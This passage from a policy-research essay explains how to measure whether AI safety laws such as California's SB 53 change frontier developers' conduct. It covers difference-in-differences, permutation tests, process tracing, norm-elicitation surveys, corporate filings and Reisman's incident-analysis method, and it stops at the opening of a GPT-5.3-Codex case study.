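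Matching also changed which countries the estimate describes. Of 66 signatories, between 42 and 47 had a close enough match. In one of the matched sets, the share with restrictions had fallen only from 70.5% to 65.9% before signing. The countries that had removed their restrictions in advance, which were central to von Stein's argument, therefore seem to be mostly missing from that set. The treaty probably constrained some governments, but specialists with thirty years of data on more than a hundred countries could not agree on how much.

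The EU Code of Practice has the same weakness as Article VIII because developers choose whether to sign it. If signatories test their models more than other companies do, an evaluator should check how much they tested in the years before they signed.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

The simplest design compares conduct before and after a rule starts. It credits the rule with everything else that happened in the same period, such as a scandal or a new kind of model. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change among companies that the rule doesn't cover:

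effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

The table gives invented figures for six developers, three of them covered by a new law. The outcome is the average number of days that outside evaluators spend testing a model before release.

| Developer | Covered by the law | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| B | Yes | 14 | 26 | +12 |
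| C | Yes | 18 | 29 | +11 |
| D | No | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| E | No | 12 | 16 | +4 |
| F | No | 10 | 16 | +6 |

Average testing time rose from 14 days to 25 among the covered developers, and from 10 to 15 among the others. The estimated effect of the law is (25 − 14) − (15 − 10), or 6 days. Comparing the covered developers before and after the law would have given 11 days. Comparing the two groups only after the law would have given 10, because the covered developers already tested for longer before it.

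The estimate is right only if the covered developers would also have added five days without the law. Nobody can check this directly, but an evaluator can see whether the two groups changed at the same rate over several earlier years. If the covered developers were already adding days faster than the other group, the estimate is too high.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used a version of this method inside a company that had issued a mandate on AI use. Early adopters had already been submitting nearly two standard deviations more code than their colleagues before they used the tools, so a direct comparison would have overstated the tools' effect. The researchers compared each engineer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among engineers whose use of AI had stayed the same. This estimated the effect of using the tools, not of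 the mandate, which they treated as a catalyst. Studies of AI rules need to make the same distinction. If developers with safety frameworks test more, the frameworks may be the cause, but this does not show that a law requiring frameworks would have the same effect on companies that did not want one.

### Too few developers for statistics

A permutation test measures how easily chance could have produced the 6-day effect. If the law made no difference, any three of the six developers could equally well have been labeled "covered", which gives 20 possible groupings. An evaluator calculates the effect for each grouping and counts the effects that are at least as large as the real one. In the example, the covered developers had the three largest increases, so only the real grouping gives 6 days or more. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1 in 20, or 0.05.

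With three covered and three uncovered developers, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.05, even if the covered developers had each added 100 days. A different result from just one developer could also raise it. If developer F had added 11 days instead of 6, three of the 20 groupings would give an effect at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value would be 0.15.

A one-sided test also checks only whether the law helped. Hafner-Burton and her co-authors point out that some institutions make matters worse. A law could do this by leading developers to replace exact promises with vague ones. A two-sided test would allow for that, but with these six companies its p-value can't go below 0.1.

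With five covered and five uncovered developers, there are 252 possible groupings, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value falls to 0.004. With nine covered and one uncovered, the total is the same, but there are only ten groupings and the minimum is 0.1. The second split is closer to reality, because the frontier laws target nearly every major company. Adding more models from the same companies doesn't raise the number of groupings, since the law covers companies rather than individual releases. The test also assumes that every grouping was equally likely, but legislators deliberately chose the largest companies.

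### Thresholds and starting dates

When a law applies only above a threshold, researchers can compare companies just above it with companies just below. A developer with revenues of $520 million probably resembles one with $480 million in most respects, but only the larger one has SB 53's heavier duties. If conduct changes sharply at the threshold, those duties are a likely cause.

This design needs dozens of companies close to the line, and hardly any developers are near SB 53's. It also requires that companies can't choose which side they fall on. A company can't easily fine-tune its revenue, but it decides how much computing power to use and could keep a model just under a limit. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is more promising because it applies to models, and there are more models than companies, though a developer may well use the same procedure for models on both sides. Any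 result would apply only near the line, so how a start-up responds when it first earns $500 million would be weak evidence of how Google responds.

Researchers can also compare places where a rule takes effect on different dates. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers used Australia to estimate what would have happened to petitions elsewhere without the tool. They got consistent results with a synthetic control, which is a mix of places without access, weighted so that its past closely matches that of the place being studied. They measured the effect of having access to the tool because they could not reliably tell who had used it. Similarly, a study of a law could measure the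 effect of the law being in force, whether or not companies obey it.

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect a year after California's, but all three bind largely the same companies. The delay therefore doesn't create largely separate groups to compare, as there are with petitions in Australia and Canada, where mostly different people start them.

Start dates can still help separate a law's effect from other causes if each duty in the law has its own. From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. If developers start reporting within 72 hours around that date, the shorter deadline is a plausible cause, but not if they had already sped up in the spring of 2026, before anyone needed to prepare.

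### Following one decision

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs how people in one company reached one decision, without using a comparison group. The researcher looks for records that would exist if one explanation were true but not if a rival explanation were.

Suppose a developer opens a round-the-clock incident desk in December 2026. The reason might be New York's 72-hour deadline, the Hugging Face breach in July, or a contract with a bank. If managers approved the desk before legislators proposed the deadline, the deadline can't have been the cause. If the desk's manual copies the statute's definition of an incident, the law at least shaped how the desk works. If the manual also requires staff to report escapes from test environments, which the law leaves out, the breach probably played a part. If the bank's contract requires such a desk, that would support the contract as the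 cause, but only if the company signed it before deciding to open the desk.

A memo that requests an incident desk and says "we need this because of the law" is weaker evidence of the law's effect than it looks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, reports that staff often cite regulatory risk to win colleagues' support for responsible-AI work. The memo's writer may have wanted the desk for years and cited the law because it was a convenient argument. The law might still have persuaded the managers who control the budget. An earlier request can help show whether it did. If managers refused the same desk in 2025 and approved it in 2026, and the only new argument was the law's deadline, the law very likely mattered.

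This method suits events too rare for statistical analysis, such as a cancelled release. It can show that a rule affected one decision, but not how large the rule's effect is across the industry.

### What goes wrong with AI developers

Companies often act before a law takes effect. The review of responsible-AI research found that forthcoming rules, including the then-pending EU AI Act, helped staff to secure investment. Suppose developers tested 60% of new models when legislators introduced a bill, 85% when the law took effect two years later, and 90% a year after that. The rise is 5 percentage points if measured from the date the law took effect, but 30 if measured from the bill's introduction. Simmons and Hopkins would count early compliance caused by the bill as part of the law's effect. However, the 30 points may also include changes unrelated to the law. An evaluator can report both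 figures and trace a few decisions made between the bill's introduction and the law taking effect to see whether the bill influenced them.

It also helps to choose outcomes that had room to improve. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and real cases, reproduces SB 53's finding that major developers already published frameworks but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Counting frameworks would probably show almost no effect, even if the law greatly improved the reporting. Researchers can measure the quality of reporting before the law by scoring old documents against the new rule. The dataset does something like this with the documentation for a model that Mistral released in late 2023, but it labels the case a violation, which is legally wrong because SB 53 did not exist then.

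A company may also apply one policy worldwide. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, companies are more likely to follow EU rules outside the EU (the "Brussels Effect") than to follow British rules outside Britain, because the EU is a larger market. If a law leads developers to improve their conduct everywhere, difference-in-differences gives an effect near zero, because places without the law improve too.

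In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, 18 models from the United States averaged 28.4 points on the transparency criteria and 16 from Europe averaged 25.6. This does not show that the AI Act has failed to make models more transparent. The Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever their developer is based, so the comparison is not between covered and uncovered models. The samples are also small, and some of the smaller providers adapt other companies' models without repeating the original developer's disclosures. It would be more useful to measure outcomes that a company can vary by place, such as launch dates, available features, or the detail it sends to each regulator.

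Developers also copy each other. Suppose a law leads covered companies to add eight days of testing, and uncovered companies add four to keep up. Difference-in-differences would then give an estimate of four days, half the true effect. If records show that uncovered companies changed only after their competitors had announced longer tests, the law probably affected them too.

Rapidly improving models can cause the opposite error, making a law's effect look larger than it is. More capable models need more testing, and the covered companies are the ones that build them. In the earlier example, if four of the six extra days were due to better models, the law added only two. An evaluator could compare models of similar ability, such as each developer's first model to reach a given score on a test of hacking skill. But developers reach that score at different times, so differences in what the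 industry knew would again affect the comparison. Because copying hides part of a law's effect and better models can inflate the estimate, an estimate affected by both isn't a reliable minimum or maximum.

### When self-policing promises held

Researchers have found clearer answers in industries with many sites and independent inspectors. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without being explicitly threatened with sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

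In an earlier paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that, on average, facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this among facilities with clean records but none among those with more troubled histories. Regulators likewise reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities with clean records. A promise therefore helped to predict good conduct only when the facility had already behaved well, as one would expect if promises partly screen for willing companies.

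Most of the large AI developers promised in 2024 to publish frameworks, before SB 53 threatened any of them with penalties, but nobody was watching them the way inspectors watch a factory. If Short and Toffel's results carry over, close scrutiny by California should most improve the conduct of companies that already kept their promises. It should do much less for those that didn't, and regulators would need to rely on enforcement instead. The comparison is loose, since a factory's emissions are easier to define than careful development of AI. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

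### A disclosure law that seems to have reduced injuries

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides better evidence on disclosure. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains that public companies that own American mines must include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly financial reports. This information was already available elsewhere, so the law mainly put it in front of investors.

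Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to mines whose owners do not. The disclosures were associated with falls of about 11% in both citations and injuries. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a draft of the study that covered 151 SEC-registered owners and measured citations per hour of inspection, so that a mine would not look safer just because inspectors came less often. In that draft, citations also fell by about 11%, but injuries fell by 13%.

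The mines also became less productive, which makes it less likely that they only changed their paperwork, since that would not slow down mining. The finding on citations is particularly useful because government inspectors issue them, whereas a mine's managers have some influence over which injuries are recorded. The effect seems to have come through investors, since share prices reacted to the disclosures.

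Companies that file with the SEC differ from other mine owners, so the study's findings still hold only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the law. The study also had many mines, a comparison group outside the law, and outcomes measured the same way before and after, all of which researchers studying AI rules lack. SB 53's transparency reports could also affect developers through investors and customers. But no inspector visits AI developers and issues citations, and disclosure scores are a poor substitute for citation records.

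### A feasible study of AI developers

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured the causal effect of a law on frontier developers. The closest is Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' count of AI Act mentions on Hugging Face, which describes what owners wrote about the Act but does not estimate what they would have written or done without it.

Researchers could use the same site to study the Act's effect on smaller developers. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Free open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from only the first two requirements. For these models, researchers could measure the change in how often developers publish training-data summaries after that date, then subtract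 the change in how often they publish details the Act does not require. This method would work even if no developer mentioned the Act, and researchers would have thousands of models to compare.

For frontier developers, the most feasible design probably also compares practices within the same companies. A researcher would list perhaps ten practices that a law requires and ten that it doesn't, matched for cost and purpose. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the role of outside evaluators, but not to publish the code needed to repeat their tests. The researcher would score every practice at eight developers each quarter, starting before the law seemed likely to pass. Suppose the share of required practices that developers followed rose from 40% before the law to 70% after it, while the share of other practices they followed rose from 35% to 50%. The estimated effect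 of the law would be 30 minus 15, or 15 percentage points.

Better models, public pressure and a single worldwide policy would affect both lists, so subtracting the change in one list's scores from the change in the other's removes much of their influence, but only if they affect both lists about equally. Legislators may also have required practices that were already spreading, which earlier scores would show.

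Companies could also move staff from the optional practices to the required ones. If the optional practices would have reached 60% without the law, the required ones would presumably have gained 25 points too, and the law's real effect would be only five points. If the law instead made managers take all safety work more seriously, it would also improve the optional practices, and the estimate of 15 points would be too low. Staffing records or interviews could help researchers tell which of these happened.

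Twenty practices can be grouped in far more ways than six companies can, so a test could produce a tiny p-value. That p-value would exaggerate the certainty, because one manager's decision may change several practices at once and legislators did not choose their list at random. Publishing each developer's result separately would be more honest. The researcher could then trace the decisions behind the largest improvements, using subpoenaed records or the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.

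Illinois offers the best opportunity to separate a rule's effect from other causes, because its audit duty for large developers begins in January 2028 and California has no equivalent. If during 2027 developers improve the records an auditor would check, but not comparable records outside the audit, the coming duty is a likely reason. Researchers would need to start scoring both kinds of records now, since developers may soon begin to prepare.

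## Measuring what the community expects

Records of conduct could show that a law changed what developers do, but not whether anyone accepts the law. The New Haven School bases authority on what the community expects, so an evaluator also has to find out what people believe will happen, and what should happen, when a developer follows or breaks a rule. Economists and philosophers have good methods for measuring such beliefs, but hardly anyone seems to have used them on AI rules.

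### Whose expectations

The group to survey depends on which decision the evaluator wants to understand. Engineers and safety staff decide whether a promised test takes place, and executives decide whether to release the model without it. Regulators and judges decide what follows a breach, but judges won't say in a survey how they would rule, so the evaluator has to rely on past rulings and official guidance instead. Investors, insurers and customers can make a breach expensive without going to court. The public elects the legislators and would suffer most from a catastrophe, but most people have never read a safety framework.

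Pooling answers from the public and safety staff can be badly misleading. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 members of the public expect California to penalise a developer that skips a promised test, and that 10% of 50 safety staff do. The combined figure is 58%, although only 10% of the people who run the tests expect a penalty.

### What will happen and what ought to happen

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines both kinds of belief more exactly in *Measuring Social Norms* (2016). An empirical expectation is a belief that enough other people follow a rule. A normative expectation is a belief that enough other people think one should follow it, or will punish those who don't. She adds that a rule is a social norm only if people prefer to follow it because of these beliefs. An engineer who would run the pathogen test even if every competitor had dropped it and her colleagues thought it pointless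 is acting on personal conviction, not a social norm.

Companies can have conditional preferences too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as showing that it will slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort. If he is right, Anthropic's conduct will depend as much on its beliefs about its competitors as on its beliefs about its duty.

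Bicchieri measures empirical expectations by measuring what people do, then asking others what they believe about it. If eight of ten developers ran a test but staff believed only three had, publishing the true number might strengthen the rule without any new penalty. For a law, the evaluator also needs to know what people think officials will do after a breach. Both kinds of belief are predictive, since later events or records can prove them wrong.

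Support for regulation is different from the belief that developers must obey a particular law. A person may want strict AI laws but regard SB 53 as a sham. A lobbyist may oppose SB 53 and still think developers must obey it until the legislature repeals it.

### A sample vignette

A vignette is a short invented case that respondents judge. Researchers write versions that differ in one feature and assign them at random, so any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce comes from that feature. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports an 11-country survey from spring 2024 whose vignettes varied what happened to jobs when firms adopted AI. Demand for strict rules was highest when workers lost jobs and the firm made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when the firm also created new jobs.

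A vignette about SB 53 might read:

> Company K trains some of the world's most capable AI models and earns more than $500 million a year. In its published safety framework, it promises that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. In March a competitor releases a powerful model. Company K releases its own the next day without running the test. It runs the test two weeks later, and the model passes.

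Half the respondents would see a version in which the framework does not mention pathogens. Everyone would then answer the same questions:

1. How acceptable was it to release the model on that day?
2. Out of 100 people who do your job at frontier developers, how many would call it unacceptable?
3. Out of ten frontier developers in Company K's position, how many would have done the same?
4. If California's Attorney General learned what happened, how likely is it that the state would seek a penalty within a year?
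5. Should the Attorney General be entitled to seek one?
6. Suppose nine of Company K's ten competitors always run this test before release. Would you have approved the release?

Question 1 asks for a personal opinion, question 2 for a normative expectation, and questions 3 and 4 for predictions. Question 5 asks whether the right official is deciding. For question 6, some respondents would instead read that only one competitor in ten runs the test. If more of them approve the release than other respondents do, people's willingness to follow the rule depends partly on what others do.

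The results in the table are invented. The last column shows the number of people who saw the version with the promise and put the chance of a penalty above 50%.

| Group | Call the release unacceptable, test promised | Call it unacceptable, no promise | Expect a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 90% | 75% | 10% |
| Product managers | 65% | 30% | 15% |
| Public | 85% | 82% | 60% |

Nearly all the safety staff think the release was wrong, and few expect a penalty. These answers don't show that they see SB 53 as a rule with authority but no control, because 75% of them condemn the release even when Company K had promised nothing. Most of their disapproval is therefore about the danger and would remain if the rule were repealed. The promise adds 15 percentage points among safety staff, 35 among product managers, who condemn the release least, and only three among the public. But disapproval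 among safety staff could rise by at most 25 points, so the promise may matter as much to them as it does to the managers.

The low figure for penalties suggests that safety staff don't believe the state would act, which officials could change by visibly enforcing the law. Staff may still run the test because they think it is right, or because they expect customers to be furious if they don't.

People's answers about Company K may also differ from what they would do a day before their own launch. The vignette measures the standard they apply to others, which is useful mainly because colleagues enforce such standards on each other.

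### Paying for accurate answers

Staff may give answers that make them or their employer look good. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found a way to reduce this bias. *Eliciting Social Norms* describes the method as having participants rate how socially appropriate each action is, and paying them if their rating matches the most common rating among the other participants. An engineer may privately think the pathogen test is silly but know that her colleagues would be appalled if someone skipped it. She would then earn more by reporting their view than her own.

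Krupka and Weber tried this on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. They compared it with a version where the players start with different amounts and the decider can take money from the other. Participants rated actions in the two versions differently. The ratings, together with concern for money, predicted changes in behaviour that most existing theories could not explain.

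The method could mislead at an AI developer because participants have to guess what everyone else will choose, and the official policy is an obvious answer to agree on. Staff might all pick the answer in the company handbook, even if everyone knows that nobody follows it. König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found in experiments with more than 1,200 people that answers did not change with how prominent the payment for matching others was. That is reassuring about the instructions, but it does not show whether people are agreeing on an actual norm or just on the official policy.

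Researchers also have to tell respondents whose answers to match. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, asked students born inside and outside the United States about tipping and punctuality, and varied the group whose ratings the students had to match. At a developer, asking staff to match "other safety staff here" could produce very different answers from asking them to match "people in California". However, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that deciders, recipients and uninvolved people reported much the same norm for the dictator game. Groups may therefore agree about a rule more than we would expect from their interests, although playing a role in a laboratory game is very different from spending ten years in a product team.

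Bicchieri and Erte Xiao's method avoids the handbook problem by starting with personal opinions. Respondents first report what they think is right, without payment, and then earn money for predicting how others answered. Suppose 70% of safety staff privately call a skipped test unacceptable, but staff predict on average that only 40% do. Those who object may then keep quiet in the launch meeting for fear of being alone, and the company could change that just by publishing the result. However, respondents have no financial incentive to be honest in the first step. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, examined whether people give respectable answers there, which would also distort the paid predictions.

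Researchers can check predictions about enforcement against what happens. A forecasting question needs a deadline and a public fact that settles it, such as "Will a court order a penalty under SB 53 before January 1, 2028?" One common score, where lower is better, takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 20% and reports 20% can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she reports zero instead, her expected score rises to 0.20.

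That question mixes several beliefs, because a low forecast may mean that developers will behave, that the state won't notice breaches, or that courts are slow. It is better to ask about each step separately. A respondent might think that the state would discover one skipped test in five and seek a penalty in half of those cases, or one penalty for every ten skipped tests. Her answers suggest that hiring investigators could do more than raising fines. Researchers can score only some of these answers, because undiscovered breaches are never recorded.

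### What recent surveys asked

Most surveys of the public measure support for regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. The question closest to the issue of authority was which party would handle AI better, and 39% answered that neither could be trusted to do a good job. Distrust of the parties could weaken acceptance of a law they pass, but the poll had no question about whether developers must obey such a law or whether they would.

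Other polls have the same limit. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes strong support for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a large majority want to require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. In the survey that Sacchi and Buzzelli describe, majorities in all 11 countries favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. These answers show that people would probably welcome outside oversight, but they may want it because they expect companies to break their promises.

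The best-known statement by developers' staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is also about what ought to happen. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories chose to sign, so their number does not show what share of staff agree, and the statement does not cover whether their employers follow existing rules.

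A survey by Movchan, a commercial agency, comes closer to measuring a prediction. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity. These are beliefs about what happens to people who object, and they matter a great deal if colleagues are supposed to enforce a framework. But the question also covers staying quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration, so the figure does not mean that 82% hid a safety problem, let alone a breach of a safety framework.

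Interviews provide similar evidence, though without percentages. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many current and former insiders at frontier companies did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said they were "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may keep concerns from outside reviewers because they expect nothing to change. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scored written policies, three of eight companies got full marks for explicitly protecting people who report violations of safety frameworks and similar commitments, and five got zero. Staff at a company with full marks may still not believe its policy, and the only way to find out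 is to ask them.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for people who work at AI companies, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, and include trivia that only insiders should know, to catch impostors. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but will make it harder to tell whether one company's staff expect more of their framework than another's. AIWI also recruits volunteers, so people with a grievance may be more likely to answer.

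As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a survey of developers' staff, outside experts or the public on how likely a developer is to face a penalty if it breaks its own framework. Even a few dozen people's answers to the vignette's fourth question would therefore be new data.

### Filings, insurance and contracts

People also reveal their expectations in documents written for other purposes. Companies that sell shares in the United States must describe the main risks to their business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages covered threats to Anthropic's business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

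Lawyers list remote risks because investors can sue over an omission but rarely over an excess of caution, so not every warning is a forecast. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's. But length is a poor measure of how dangerous people think a company is. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words, more than three times as many as Meta, and few people think it is that much more dangerous.

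An evaluator can learn more from changes between drafts than from length, especially if a vague warning about "regulation" becomes a warning about a named law. The accounts can be even more useful, because American accounting rules require a company to record an expected loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. That entry is close to a forecast that the company backs with money. For SB 53, the amounts may be too small to notice in the accounts. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of sales.

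Insurers' prices are evidence of what they expect developers to do, because insurers lose money if they misjudge it. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $4 million a year for cover, or $3 million if an outside auditor confirms that it follows its framework. The insurer apparently expects to pay out less on audited developers. The discount would look the same whether the insurer thinks that audits make companies careful or that careful companies agree to audits. Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophe, in which case insurers' prices would be weak evidence about the largest risks.

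Customers' contracts can show both kinds of expectation. A bank that insists on a right to end its contract if a developer breaks its safety framework believes that a breach is possible and should have consequences. A standard promise to "comply with all applicable laws" shows neither belief. The reason for a clause also matters. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that customers might demand extra contractual protections because of its dispute with the Pentagon, rather than because of doubts about its safety tests.

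### Lobbying positions

When a company lobbies, it shows who it wants to make decisions, at least in public. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A company that already complies with a rule gives up little by endorsing it, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a more demanding one. Its stance on enforcement is more informative. Anthropic argued in *Compliance framework SB53* that the law should explicitly forbid a developer to lie about complying with its framework, which would expose Anthropic itself to penalties.

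In a separate policy paper, Anthropic also opposed federal pre-emption of state AI laws unless Congress enacts a rigorous federal regime. Yet The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI plan a safety standards body without government oversight. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted a US-led body resembling the one that polices American stockbrokers. A federal agency oversees that body, unlike the one the companies reportedly plan. A company can consistently support both a state law and a private standard-setter, but an evaluator should ask which it would follow if the two conflicted.

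### How companies justify a departure

A company that departs from a rule usually gives a reason, and the reason shows what it thinks its audience will accept. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule, even if the exception does not apply. The table adapts this idea to invented statements by a developer that released a model without a promised test.

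| Type of reason | Example | What it suggests about the rule's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the duty | "California has no right to regulate how we train models" | The developer rejects the rule, though it may accept a court's ruling on it |
| Disputes the meaning | "The promise covers new models, and this is an update" | It accepts the rule but wants a narrower one |
| Pleads an excuse | "Our testing contractor's laboratory flooded" | It accepts that it owed the test |
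| Disputes the facts | "We did run the test" | It accepts that skipping the test would have been wrong |
| Wants the rule changed | "Nobody can measure this threshold reliably" | It accepts the rule if it keeps to it until the change |

Coders should treat each reason separately, because companies often give several. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it pointed to competitors, which makes the duty conditional on what others do. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, it also cited growing uncertainty about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. This second reason is a complaint that the rule was hard to apply, and it would hold even without competitors. When xAI argued that its limit on lying did not apply to coding models, it disputed the rule's meaning without rejecting the rule, but a company that wins enough such arguments will be left with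 a rule that covers very little.

A developer can deny a duty and still accept legal authority. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a district court largely sided with it in August 2026. An appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Nolan reports that the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic denies that the Pentagon's decision was lawful, but by suing, it treats the courts as entitled to settle the matter.

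Two coders can classify the statements the way they score disclosures, but they should also record the audience for each one. A company may tell a court that its framework is a flexible statement of aims and tell customers that it is a firm commitment. Lawyers may have written both statements, and neither is necessarily sincere. Even an insincere excuse is evidence of what the audience expects, because a company would not invent a flooded laboratory to excuse a missed test unless it thought the audience believed the test was owed. To learn what the company itself believes, coders can check whether it keeps to its reading when the reading is inconvenient. For example, a developer that says its testing promise doesn't cover updates should not count tests of updates when it advertises how often it keeps that promise.

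## Using disputes and incidents to test whether a rule is in force

When a company gives an excuse for departing from a rule, other people accept the excuse, reject it or ignore it. Reisman thought such reactions were some of the best evidence of which rules are in force. In *International Incidents*, a collection of case studies from Yale Law School, Willard and Reisman (1988) argued that many standards of acceptable conduct between states come far less from court judgments and statutes than lawyers assume. To find these standards, they studied clashes in which one state accused another of going too far, and what happened next.

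### The official rule and the working rule

The method depends on Reisman's distinction between a group's myth system, the official picture of its rules, and its operational code, the rules its members apply to one another in practice. Suppose a motorway has a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, but the police stop almost nobody driving below 75. A driver fined at 68 feels wronged, and her friends agree, but a driver fined at 95 gets no sympathy. The operational code therefore sets its own limit of about 75, which people will defend. Someone who had read only the road signs would misjudge how people drive, and someone who saw cars passing at 70 would be wrong to conclude that there was no limit.

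People rarely write down an operational code, and they may deny having one. A dispute makes the code easier to see because those involved have to say what they consider acceptable, and everyone else has to decide whether to respond.

One chapter in Willard and Reisman's collection is about Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor that broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for the damage the object does on the ground. Canada claimed about C$6 million, only part of what it had spent on the search and clean-up. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting that the treaty required it to. The official rule was full compensation, but judging by what the two governments did, the working rule was closer to paying a substantial part without discussing liability. The Soviet Union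 may also have been buying goodwill, in which case there was no working rule. We can't tell from one settlement which reading is right, but a second crash involving a different pair of countries might provide the evidence.

### The method in six steps

Adapted to AI developers, the procedure looks like this:

1. Write down what the rule required on the day of the incident, using the version then in force.
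2. Establish what happened, and keep the facts that both sides accept apart from those in dispute.
3. Record what each side claimed that the rule allowed or required, and when it first made the claim.
4. List everyone who had the power to respond, and what each could have done. The list might include a prosecutor, large customers, investors, competitors and the company's own engineers.
5. Record what each of them did. If someone did nothing, find out whether they knew about the incident.
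6. State the working rule that best explains the reactions, then the best rival explanation, and name a future event that would separate the two.

The date in the third step matters because a company can invent an interpretation after someone complains. An interpretation that engineers put in a manual a year before the complaint deserves more weight. The fourth step comes before the fifth because the people who say the most about an incident are often not those who could have done the most about it. For example, a campaign group may issue a dozen statements while the company's biggest customer renews its contract without comment.

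Reisman intended the method for conflicts that no court would settle, which include most conflicts between states. AI developers are subject to courts, but a case can take years, and in the meantime companies have to decide what they can get away with. When a court does rule, an evaluator can treat the judgment as another reaction and give it more weight than most.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

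OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, which used competition puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI reasoned that it could not rule out High capability, so it applied the matching safeguards as a precaution.

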